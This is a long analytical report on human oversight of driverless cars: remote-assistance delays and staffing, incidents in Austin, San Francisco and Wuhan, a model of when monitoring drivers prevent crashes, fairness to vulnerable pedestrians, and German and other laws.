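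Tesla's staff also wait for a request from the car or a rider. They can then change the car's path, restart its systems, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can also drive it themselves, which Tesla describes as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says that a remote driver can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph, and that the car enforces a limit of 10 mph.

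The low speed limit removes much of the danger. If the signal takes 0.15 seconds each way and the remote driver reacts in one second, a car on a dry road needs about 7 metres to stop at 10 mph and little more than one metre at 2 mph. But even a slow car can run over a toddler standing too close for the cameras to see, and a remote driver cannot get out and look.

Remote driving could still be safer than leaving a car in a dangerous place until a field crew arrives, so Tesla's approach offers more help than Waymo's once a car is stuck. It offers no more protection to someone who steps in front of a car travelling at normal speed, because the remote driver cannot take control until the car has almost stopped.

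### How far does a car travel during the delay?

Engineers call the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent latency. When a person reacts to something on a video feed, the delay counts twice, because the picture has to reach the person and the command has to travel back:

distance before braking = speed × (delay to the person + reaction time + delay back)

Waymo's agents cannot brake its cars. The table shows what would happen if they could, and if an agent was already watching when a pedestrian stepped in front of a car traveling at 25 mph. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. As in the earlier examples, the table assumes a one-second reaction and hard braking on a dry road. The last row shows what would happen if braking had to wait for an answer to a request, with five seconds as an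 example of "a matter of seconds".

| Who starts the braking | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver in the car | 1.0 s | 11 m | 20 m |
| Remote driver, 150 ms each way | 1.3 s | 15 m | 23 m |
| Remote driver, 250 ms each way | 1.5 s | 17 m | 26 m |
| Remote driver, 500 ms each way | 2.0 s | 22 m | 31 m |
| Agent answering a request | 5.0 s | 56 m | 65 m |

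If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the alert driver in the car hits them at 19 mph. The remote driver with the faster connection starts braking half a metre before the impact and hits them at 24 mph. With the slower connection, the car does not slow down before hitting them.

These assumptions are favourable because the remote driver is already watching the right car. If that person instead needed 2.7 seconds to take over, the average in experiments, the car would travel another 19 metres. Moving them from the Philippines to the United States would save about 2 metres, so attention matters much more than distance for emergency braking.

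Remote help is most useful when the car has stopped somewhere safe and the question can wait. For example, an agent can find a way round a fallen branch or notice that a car is blocking a dropped kerb. An agent may also be able to help an older man who has fallen beside a stationary car, but only if something prompts the car to contact the agent before it moves. The agent can do nothing about a child stepping out from between parked cars, a pedestrian the software has not detected, or brakes that fail on a hill.

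### What Markey found

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), published on 31 March, contains the companies' answers and the conclusions of Markey's staff. The delays varied considerably. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst-case delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
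| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | No |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |

Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's gap in the table therefore matters most, because Tesla is the only company whose staff may drive remotely. Tesla said that its system checks the connection before it accepts commands.

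For the other companies, a delay of a few tenths of a second is less worrying than the report implies. If an agent's picture of the street is slightly out of date, the car's sensors can still detect a person who has since walked into its path. Several companies design their cars to pull over if the connection fails, which Markey's staff take as a sign that the cars depend on people. They are partly right, because a car may need help to finish a difficult trip, but it does not need the connection to brake.

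None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often staff help. California's records have since given a partial answer for Waymo. Its remote team helped with more than 70 stops an hour in the state, day and night, between July and September 2026. The cars therefore still routinely use human help, but the figure does not show how many of those stops involved any danger.

The report also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents and hold Philippine driving licences. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas agents. Waymo replies that it trains them in local American road rules, tests them for each type of request and leaves the most complex work to staff in the United States. The possibility that agents might not know those rules well enough seems more concerning than their distance, since an agent's answer may determine whether a car follows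 the rules.

### How many people are on duty?

Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty, or one for every 43 cars, dates from February 2026. With the same number of agents, there would have been one for every 64 cars by the November recall. Waymo has probably hired more people since February, and it says its cars now need help less often per mile. But it keeps its staffing ratio confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether hiring has kept pace with the fleet.

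Waymo defends these numbers by saying that its agents give advice and do not drive. If they had to watch every car, as a safety driver does, the company would need thousands of people on each shift. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Koopman accepts that the agents are not full remote operators, but argues that they are drivers "in a very real sense". Waymo is right that the agents do not operate the brakes, but Koopman's description fits better when the car acts on an agent's answer and cannot easily check it.

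Agents should get less bored than safety drivers, because they handle short tasks instead of watching an uneventful road. But they have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds, and Waymo measures their performance by handling time as well as correctness. The company bans personal phones from the work area and retests agents every six months. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

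### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB investigators found from video that an empty Waymo car, coming the other way on the undivided road, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the next westbound lane.

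The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. A car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited until the bus folded in its stop arms. Asking a person made the outcome worse in this case. The NTSB is still investigating and has not explained the mistake, but the question's poor wording may have caused it. The question had two parts, and an agent would have given the same answer whether they thought the vehicle was not a school bus or thought its lights were off.

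Markey's staff ask whether the agent had an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's overseas staffing did not cause this error. A delay of a fraction of a second probably doesn't explain it either, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove past.

The case exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. The software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because the sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not resolve itself. The agent's answer is then the main safeguard, and a mistake in it may go uncaught.

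Even rare mistakes add up. At a hypothetical rate of one wrong answer in every 10,000 assisted stops, California's figures would imply about 16 wrong answers from agents in three months, though most would probably be harmless. No company publishes its real error rate. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, found in 2025 that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's recommended practice, but the public can't learn from that finding how often agents are wrong.

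Waymo could require two remote agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, because passing one by mistake could put a child in danger, while stopping by mistake would only make the car wait. Both agents might misread the same video, so some risk would remain. Waiting until a stopped school bus folds in its stop arms or drives away would be safer still.

### The San Francisco power cut

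On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many did so at once that requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

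A simple calculation shows how such a backlog forms:

time to clear the backlog = requests waiting × time per request / agents available

If 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 140 a minute, which is ample on a normal day. If 1,500 requests arrive together, the last car waits almost 11 minutes. The 30 seconds is a guess, and the wait would be longer if only some agents were certified for that type of question. Every stopped car also adds to the congestion around the other cars.

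Mission Local (2025) reports that Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 pm and had cars back on the road on Sunday afternoon. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing in March 2026. That is more than Bloomberg's estimate of the company's whole San Francisco fleet ten months later, so the number probably counts some cars more than once.

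People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also said that Waymo was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo attributed the delays on its emergency hotline to the surge in requests from cars, which had also slowed its answers to the cars.

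Waymo apologised at the hearing, but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Its main technical fix was to tell the cars when the power is out, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer checks. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes some human oversight, which is reasonable only if the cars handle dark signals well on their own. Seven thousand crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many needed an agent's approval.

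### The Wuhan outage

A larger part of the system appears to have failed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind, but no injuries were reported, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

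One passenger, named Lu, was stranded for nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while trucks sped past on both sides. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, he says he could not get through on the car's emergency system, and his video shows the calls ending automatically. Another passenger reached an operator within seconds and got out safely. Leaving the car would have been dangerous for a parent with a small child or a passenger with a walking frame, who would have had to cross lanes of fast traffic.

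The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. An operator also told one passenger that there was a network fault. But this explanation remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published the specific cause or its remedies by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

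If this account is correct, Wuhan's problem was different from San Francisco's. In San Francisco, Waymo's agents could still communicate with its cars but had more requests than they could answer. In Wuhan, the cars could not reach the agents, so hiring more agents would not have helped. The remedy is a car that can leave the traffic lane without a connection. Waymo says its cars can do this, but its description does not prove that hundreds could find somewhere to park at the same time.

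China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the outage and started again in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard would require cars to cope by themselves when remote assistance fails.

### Help after a collision

Remote staff can be most useful after a crash that injures a pedestrian, especially if the car is empty and the street is quiet. Waymo gives this work to its Event Response Team, senior agents in the United States who talk to passengers and police, arrange towing and collect evidence. After the Santa Monica collision, an agent called 911. Without such a call, an older person injured at night might have to wait for a passer-by.

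The team can also help emergency crews move a car. When the police officer drove a Waymo car into a parking garage, the whole episode took less than three minutes, according to Waymo's account in Axios. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco shows how much this help depends on staff being free to answer.

Waymo told Markey that an alert should reach an agent about a tenth of a second after a collision, and that the car will pull over whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Pulling over is dangerous if someone is under the car, as the Cruise crash of 2023 showed. Even an alert as fast as Waymo's would have given Cruise's staff less than two seconds to respond before the car moved again.

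Waymo did not explain in its letter how its cars detect a possible collision with a person, or whether they stay stopped after one. An agent can check the cameras, but these may not show what is under the car, so someone at the scene may need to confirm that the car can safely move.

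## Are crashes unavoidable when no one can take control?

Some crashes are unavoidable when no one can take control, but fewer than common sense suggests. Backup systems prevent some crashes with nobody at the wheel, and other failures happen too fast for a person to help. A driver monitoring the system can prevent some of the rest. The net effect on street safety depends on how often the system fails and how many new crashes the driver causes.

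### The argument and its defenders

The argument has four premises:

1. Every computer system sometimes fails.
2. Some failures of a self-driving vehicle lead towards a collision.
3. If no person can take control, nothing else prevents that collision.
4. A person who could take control would prevent it.

If all four are true, driverless vehicles make some crashes unavoidable and need human oversight.

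American trade unions defend this conclusion most actively. In a Teamsters (2024) statement, vice-president Chris Griswold said automated vehicles should not operate "without a human driver behind the wheel". The union, which represents many truck and delivery drivers, also backs a Massachusetts bill that would require a human operator in every automated vehicle. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) quotes Jack Maier, a UPS driver, who told lawmakers that when a ball rolls into the street, "a small child isn't far behind it".

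Maier's example supports human driving better than it supports the bill. Maier is already driving when the ball appears and can brake at once. The bill's operator would be watching a computer drive, and would first have to judge whether it was going to slow down.

Minneapolis came close to adopting such a rule. The proposal called for each car to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, with "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). The council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them, calling them a back-door ban. On 15 October 2026, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the number needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Supporters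 said the rules would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Some of them would therefore want a person in the car even if it made no difference to safety, though this doesn't weaken the safety argument.

Waymo called the Minneapolis proposal a "de facto ban". When Boston considered a similar rule, a company spokesman said the city would be banning driverless cars "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside's *Will Boston Wage War on Waymo?*.

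Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told a California Senate hearing in March 2026 that every self-driving car in the state needs "significant human babysitting" by remote staff, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). But Cummings also warned that people in vehicles tend to become complacent, which is a problem when unreliable technology depends on them. If both points are right, self-driving cars need help from people who are often not ready to give it.

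### Do the premises hold?

Few people dispute that computers fail. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* says of Waymo's planned London trial that "there must be no mistakes, from day one". No driver, human or automated, has met that standard. Some failures clearly lead towards a crash. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that Phoenix Stremski told a Minneapolis hearing her Tesla had tried to drive into a 15-foot-deep ditch during roadworks.

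Even when no one can take control, something else can sometimes prevent the collision. A backup computer can stop a car whose main computer has failed, and a separate collision-avoidance system may brake for someone the main software has misjudged. Other people can also brake or jump out of the way. The premise that a crash is unavoidable holds only for errors that get past all of these, such as when Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

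Calling a crash "unavoidable" can also obscure an earlier decision. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman criticises companies for using the word. In January 2026 a Zoox robotaxi hit a parked vehicle's door as the driver opened it, and Zoox said that "contact was unavoidable". Koopman replies that a careful driver who has just watched someone park on a busy shopping street would expect the door to open, and would slow down or move over. It isn't known whether the Zoox robotaxi had a similar clue that the door might open.

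Koopman's point also applies to critics of driverless vehicles. A crash that nobody can prevent in the last second may have been easy to prevent by slowing down ten seconds earlier, and software can do that just as a person can.

A person would prevent the collision in some failures but not in others. The Cruise crash is one of the best cases for human control. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) remarks that a human driver would probably have stopped instead of dragging the woman to the kerb. After the car set off again, it moved for about seven seconds. A monitoring driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds could have stopped it roughly four seconds sooner, and one who had felt the impact might have kept it from setting off at all. However, the human driver who first hit the woman fled, so having a person in control does not guarantee a safe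 response.

If a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, the average driver monitoring the system would not brake in time. People also fail to brake when they have more time. Dillon Angulo told the California senators about the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The two were standing beside the road when a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, went through a junction at about 62 mph with a driver at the wheel. Angulo said that for a pedestrian there is "no meaningful difference" between driver assistance and a more advanced system if the vehicle fails to brake.

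A person who takes control can also cause a crash. In 2018 a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car moving towards the test vehicle's lane, took control and swerved right. The driver had not seen a motorcyclist who had just moved into that lane to pass, and the vehicle hit and injured the rider. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that, in a simulation, the software would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. The simulation is the company's own, but the driver's mistake is plausible because there was no time to check for a second danger while reacting to the first.

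Remote staff can also make mistakes. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) describes an incident in which a Waymo worker told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the screen but had already turned red. Cummings uses the incident as a warning about delayed video.

The argument therefore supports only the claim that a person who can take control will prevent some of the failures that nothing else would have stopped. Its defenders conclude that every car should have such a person, but that follows only if the person prevents more harm than they cause.

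### When does a monitoring driver help?

Let f be the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that would end in a collision if nobody stepped in, after any backup system has done what it can. Let p be the share of those failures that the monitoring driver catches, and e the rate of new collisions the driver causes. Then

collisions without the driver = f

collisions with the driver = (1 − p)f + e

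The driver reduces collisions only when the system's failure rate, f, is greater than e/p.

The share p is an average over very different failures. Someone who catches most failures that leave several seconds to act may catch almost none that leave only one. The two cases below are hypothetical, and all the numbers are invented to show how the model works.

| Per million miles | Hypothetical immature system | Hypothetical mature system |
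|---|---|---|
| Failures that leave several seconds to act | 8 | 0.05 |
| Failures that leave about one second | 2 | 0.05 |
| All dangerous failures (f) | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share of the slower failures caught | 75% | 40% |
| Share of the sudden failures caught | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all failures caught (p) | 62% | 25% |
| Collisions prevented (pf) | 6.2 | 0.025 |
| New collisions caused (e) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
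| Collisions without the driver | 10 | 0.1 |
| Collisions with the driver | 4.3 | 0.125 |

The driver cuts collisions by more than half with the immature system but raises them by a quarter with the mature one. With the mature system, the driver catches a smaller share of failures because it is hard to keep watching a car that almost never fails, and because engineers in this example have removed most of the slower failures. The driver also has less reason to intervene and so causes fewer new collisions, but this rate has fallen only tenfold, while the failure rate has fallen a hundredfold.

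The second result is sensitive to e. If the driver caused 0.01 collisions per million miles instead of 0.05, the driver would still help, but would prevent only one collision every 67 million miles. The model also counts every collision equally. A real comparison would weight them by severity, since a driver who prevents ten scraped bumpers but causes one death has done more harm than good.

Data from Phoenix provide a value for pf. Waymo's safety drivers there prevented an estimated 4.8 contacts per million miles with the company's 2019 software. There is no comparable figure for e, only incidents such as the one in Mountain View.

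The crash record of Waymo's current cars sets an upper limit on how many crashes a monitoring driver could prevent. The cars had seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so even a perfect monitoring driver would have prevented only one such crash every 39 million miles. At an average speed of 15 mph, that is 2.6 million hours of watching, or about 1,300 people working full time for a year. If drivers took over for one mile in every 13 and drove those miles no better than the human benchmark, they would injure as many pedestrians as they could save. A disciplined driver would take over much less often, so the record does not prove that monitoring would do harm, but it shows that the possible gain for pedestrians is small.

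Self-driving cars can also cause harm without a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, until a police officer got in and drove it away. Koopman told Axios that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". A person already in the driver's seat could have cleared the road in seconds. That person would probably also have kept the car behind a stopped school bus, since the rule is simple and there is plenty of time to follow it.

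The failure rate can also rise suddenly after a software update or in a new city. One software release in August 2025 changed how thousands of Waymo cars behaved around school buses, and nobody outside the company could have known that the failure rate had risen. Minneapolis has far more snow than any city in Waymo's published comparison, so that comparison is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be there in winter. This is a good reason to have monitoring drivers through at least a first winter, as Waymo did when it began testing in the city, but a weaker reason to require them indefinitely.

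The model leaves out another arrangement, in which a person drives and the computer steps in. The Transport Workers Union told the California hearing that it welcomes automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring but opposes technology that replaces the operator. Some evidence supports this order of roles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites Goodall's estimate that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. This is evidence against making a person watch a computer, but not against driverless vehicles, which do not depend on a person watching the road.

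### What would waiting cost?

Opponents of a human-monitor rule say its defenders compare driverless cars with perfection instead of with the human drivers they would replace. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, and "the human driver is the control group". If a rule keeps a safer fleet off the road, people keep driving those miles and some of them hit pedestrians.

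The number of crashes that waiting would cause depends on which estimate of the human crash rate is used. If a rule left 100 million miles of city driving to people, they would have about 34 pedestrian injury crashes at Waymo's estimate of the human rate, or about eight at the lower rate from the IIHS study. Waymo's cars would have about three over the same distance. But they would also have to drive empty between passengers, and if almost half their miles were empty, as in California, the extra driving would raise the figure to about five. On these assumptions, waiting would lead to somewhere between three and 29 more pedestrian injury crashes per 100 million miles.

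That estimate covers only Waymo and only injuries. At the California hearing, Ariel Wolf, counsel for the industry's trade association, first said that automated vehicles had reduced serious injuries and crashes by 92%, then, in answer to a question, spoke of a reduction of up to 92% in fatalities. No fleet has driven far enough to support the claim about fatalities, and companies that do not publish their mileage have not shown the reduction in serious injuries and crashes either.

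The harm from waiting also depends on whether the rule really keeps the cars away. If a company paid for monitoring drivers and ran the same service, nobody would have to wait. When Waymo calls the Minneapolis rule a ban, it is really saying that the service would cost too much with paid drivers. It is probably right, since removing the driver's wage is much of the point of a driverless taxi. A temporary requirement for a new city or a new version of the software would cause much less delay.

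Some robotaxi miles would not replace human driving. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that cheap robotaxis could draw people from buses and trains, which are safer per passenger-mile, and add trips that nobody would otherwise make. Koopman therefore prefers to measure deaths per capita. The added trips may still be worthwhile, particularly for people who cannot drive.

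Many blind people make that case. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly and that he might choose a driverless car if he could. Rodney Stanford, who leads an organisation of blind New Yorkers, welcomed driverless taxis, saying "We're all in" (Streetsblog Empire State, *Bronx Pols Push to Kill Waymo Before It Can Grow*). The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argues that requiring a human driver "voids the usefulness" of the cars for people, including some older people, who cannot or do not want to ride with someone else (Worcester Business Journal).

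"Voids" is too strong, because a monitoring driver on a company's payroll would have less freedom to refuse a guide dog than a rideshare driver has. Some of the benefit would therefore remain, at a higher fare. Some passengers also need a person with them. Arthur Gufling, who drives patients for a Boston health centre, told the Massachusetts briefing that he is trained in first aid and checks that each client is safe before setting off. Other disabled travellers doubt that the industry will serve them at all. Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* objects to a Missouri bill that would stop cities from requiring wheelchair-accessible robotaxis. An older person with a walking frame could gain a ride from driverless cars but lose a helpful driver and face a new risk at the crossing.

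### Can a good average be unfair?

Reducing total deaths does not settle who should bear the remaining risk. In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Koopman expects hardly anyone would accept this, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year.

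The example is persuasive partly because the cars in it break the law and could obviously be fixed. Koopman and Widen quote a purer example from Goodall, in which a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable, even though it saves 900 lives overall. They also cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report recommending that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Koopman makes this one of several minimum requirements that a fleet must meet separately, so a good score on one cannot offset a bad score on another. Once a fleet meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

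This test is better than the average alone but hard to apply. Nothing in Waymo's few pedestrian injuries suggests that it has shifted risk onto children, but without the victims' ages, outsiders cannot rule out that children benefit less than others. Outsiders cannot begin the calculation for the other companies.

A failed test also would not automatically justify requiring a monitoring driver. Such a driver can do more for an older woman halfway across a wide road than for a child who darts out between parked cars. Maier and others defend the requirement with the example of a small child, but it would probably protect older pedestrians more than children.

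The public may also want a larger safety margin than the average implies. Koopman and Widen cite Liu et al. (2018), which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's pedestrian record is about 13 times as good as its own benchmark and about three times as good as the lower one. Public tolerance doesn't make the risk fair, but if people merely tolerate a fleet, they may withdraw their permission after one bad crash.

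### Consent and responsibility

According to *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a paper on ethics in vehicle design, whether a risk imposed on a road user is acceptable should depend partly on how vulnerable the person is, whether they took on the risk voluntarily, and whether they consented to it. A robotaxi passenger has chosen the trip and is protected by a steel shell and an airbag, whereas a seven-year-old on the pavement is much easier to injure and has neither chosen the risk nor been asked to accept it.

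Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so public decisions have to replace individual consent. This gives votes like the one in Minneapolis some moral weight, whichever way they go. They are an imperfect substitute for the consent of the people most at risk, because children can't vote and depend on adults who may also want cheap taxis.

Some critics think even a good average safety record cannot make up for missing consent. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes one who compares road trials with drug trials and argues that regilators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. The critic rejects the defence that human drivers would have caused similar harm anyway. The comparison is right about consent, since patients in a trial agree to take part, unlike pedestrians. But it is less convincing about the deaths, because a drug trial measures them against a control group.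 If patients on the new drug did much better, stopping the trial to protect them would make no sense.

A monitoring driver does not restore the pedestrian's consent, but might seem to restore responsibility by giving people somebody to blame. After the Tempe crash, the safety driver took most of the blame, while Uber, which had designed the arrangement, faced no charges. At the California hearing, Robert O'Dowd of the Dawn Project, which campaigns against unsafe software, accused Tesla of "opting to blame the humans" whenever its defects cause a crash. Under the Minneapolis proposal, the monitoring driver could have been earning the minimum wage.

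According to Koopman and Widen's summary, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that manufacturers should answer for the automated system, instead of the people in the vehicle. This seems fairer, since the company decides how the car drives and can correct every copy of the system. Wolf said liability can also be simpler to settle when one company owns and runs the whole fleet. But holding a company responsible when no one is at the wheel depends on it disclosing the crash data, and neither point helps an injured pedestrian if it doesn't.

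People with authority at the scene may also need some control over the car, even when it is empty. Tsipursky argues that regulators should require evidence that authorised people have a reliable way to intervene. Giving police officers a way to move a stopped car in ten seconds would meet much of the demand for human control in slow emergencies, and would cost far less than putting a driver in every car.

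### What do companies owe children and frail people?

Most people accept that a driver owes more care to a child or a frail person than to a healthy adult, because children and frail people are less able to protect themselves. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of experts' views, found that protecting vulnerable road users was a recurring theme, and one expert called safety a moral responsibility. The European Commission's report suggests that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk on the road.

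A computer will not do this unless its designers measure risk from the perspective of other road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that the risk to those road users generally differs from the risk the vehicle calculates. A 20 mph collision may kill an 80-year-old pedestrian but poses little risk to a passenger, and none if the car is empty.

The duty can therefore delay passengers, although they chose the trip, and an empty car has no one to delay. A car that passes 200 metres of school frontage at 15 mph instead of 25 takes about 12 seconds longer. As the earlier stopping-distance example showed, that difference in speed can decide whether a car stops in time or hits a child at 19 mph.

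## What human oversight does the law require?

Most laws that allow driverless vehicles do not require anyone inside them. Germany and Japan require a person to supervise, usually from a distance, while Texas relies largely on the company's assurances. California sets standards for remote staff and can order a company to put people back in its cars. The best-known attempt to require a licensed driver in every car failed in Minneapolis in October 2026.

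| Place | Must someone be in a driverless vehicle? | What must people elsewhere do? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Only during testing | A technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres | In force |
| Japan | No, if someone supervises remotely | A supervisor must monitor the service | In force since 2023 |
| China | Yes, unless a city allows remote staff for fully automated taxis | At least one person must be on duty for every three such taxis | Trial guidelines from 2023 |
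| Great Britain | Depends on what the government authorises | A licensed operator must oversee trips with nobody in charge on board | Act passed in 2024, safety principles in draft in September 2026 |
| California | In the first stage of testing, or if the state orders it | Trained staff must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Adopted in April 2026 and phased in |
| Texas | No | The state lists no requirement | Enforced since 28 May 2026 |
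| Minneapolis (proposal) | Yes, a licensed driver | – | Vetoed |

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles since 2021, but only in areas that the authorities have approved. The law requires a "technical supervisor" in place of a driver. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey by the parliament's research service, the supervisor must be a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. Only the vehicle's own systems steer it, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, although a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since 2025.

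The law lists ten things the vehicle must be able to do. It must drive without constant supervision, obey traffic rules and avoid collisions. It must also recognise its limits. If it reaches a limit, develops a fault that affects its driving or loses its radio link, it must enter a minimal risk condition. Once stopped, it must suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

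German law defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on. In Wuhan, Baidu cars reportedly stopped among moving trucks on a ring road because they had lost their connection. Such a stop would probably not meet the German definition.

The ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) requires supervisors to have a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence and no more than three penalty points. They can delegate work to people with three years' experience in the motor or transport trade, who must retrain every year and pass a practical test with simulated faults. An engineering degree helps someone diagnose a failed sensor, but it does little to help them judge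 whether a school bus has its lights on, which a remote assistant got wrong in Austin.

After a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out why before letting it continue. If a defect caused the stop, a person has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. A similar rule would have protected the woman under the Cruise car in San Francisco, but this one might not have applied. The car had stopped only briefly and was still searching for a place to pull over, so it had arguably not reached its minimal risk condition. The ordinance also makes an exception for a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic. The vehicle must leave the road immediately, with no requirement that anyone check underneath it first, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data.

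The ordinance's rules on worn or broken parts are more thorough. The vehicle's owner must arrange a test drive and a check of the brakes, steering, tyres and sensors every day, and a full inspection every 90 days. Changes to an approved vehicle need permission from the federal motor transport authority before anyone uses them. If the authority applies this rule to software updates, an outside examiner might catch a fault like the one Waymo introduced in August 2025, though the examiner might miss it too.

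During testing, Germany requires a technical supervisor on board who can override the system immediately. Once the authorities have approved the system, the law no longer requires a person on board. This order is sensible because a monitoring driver prevents most crashes when the system still fails often.

Under German law, the vehicle's owner must compensate an injured pedestrian whether or not anyone was at fault, and a technical defect is generally no excuse. The pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer without first proving what the software did wrong. The owner must also store data for investigating crashes and near misses, including each time the system was switched on or off, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

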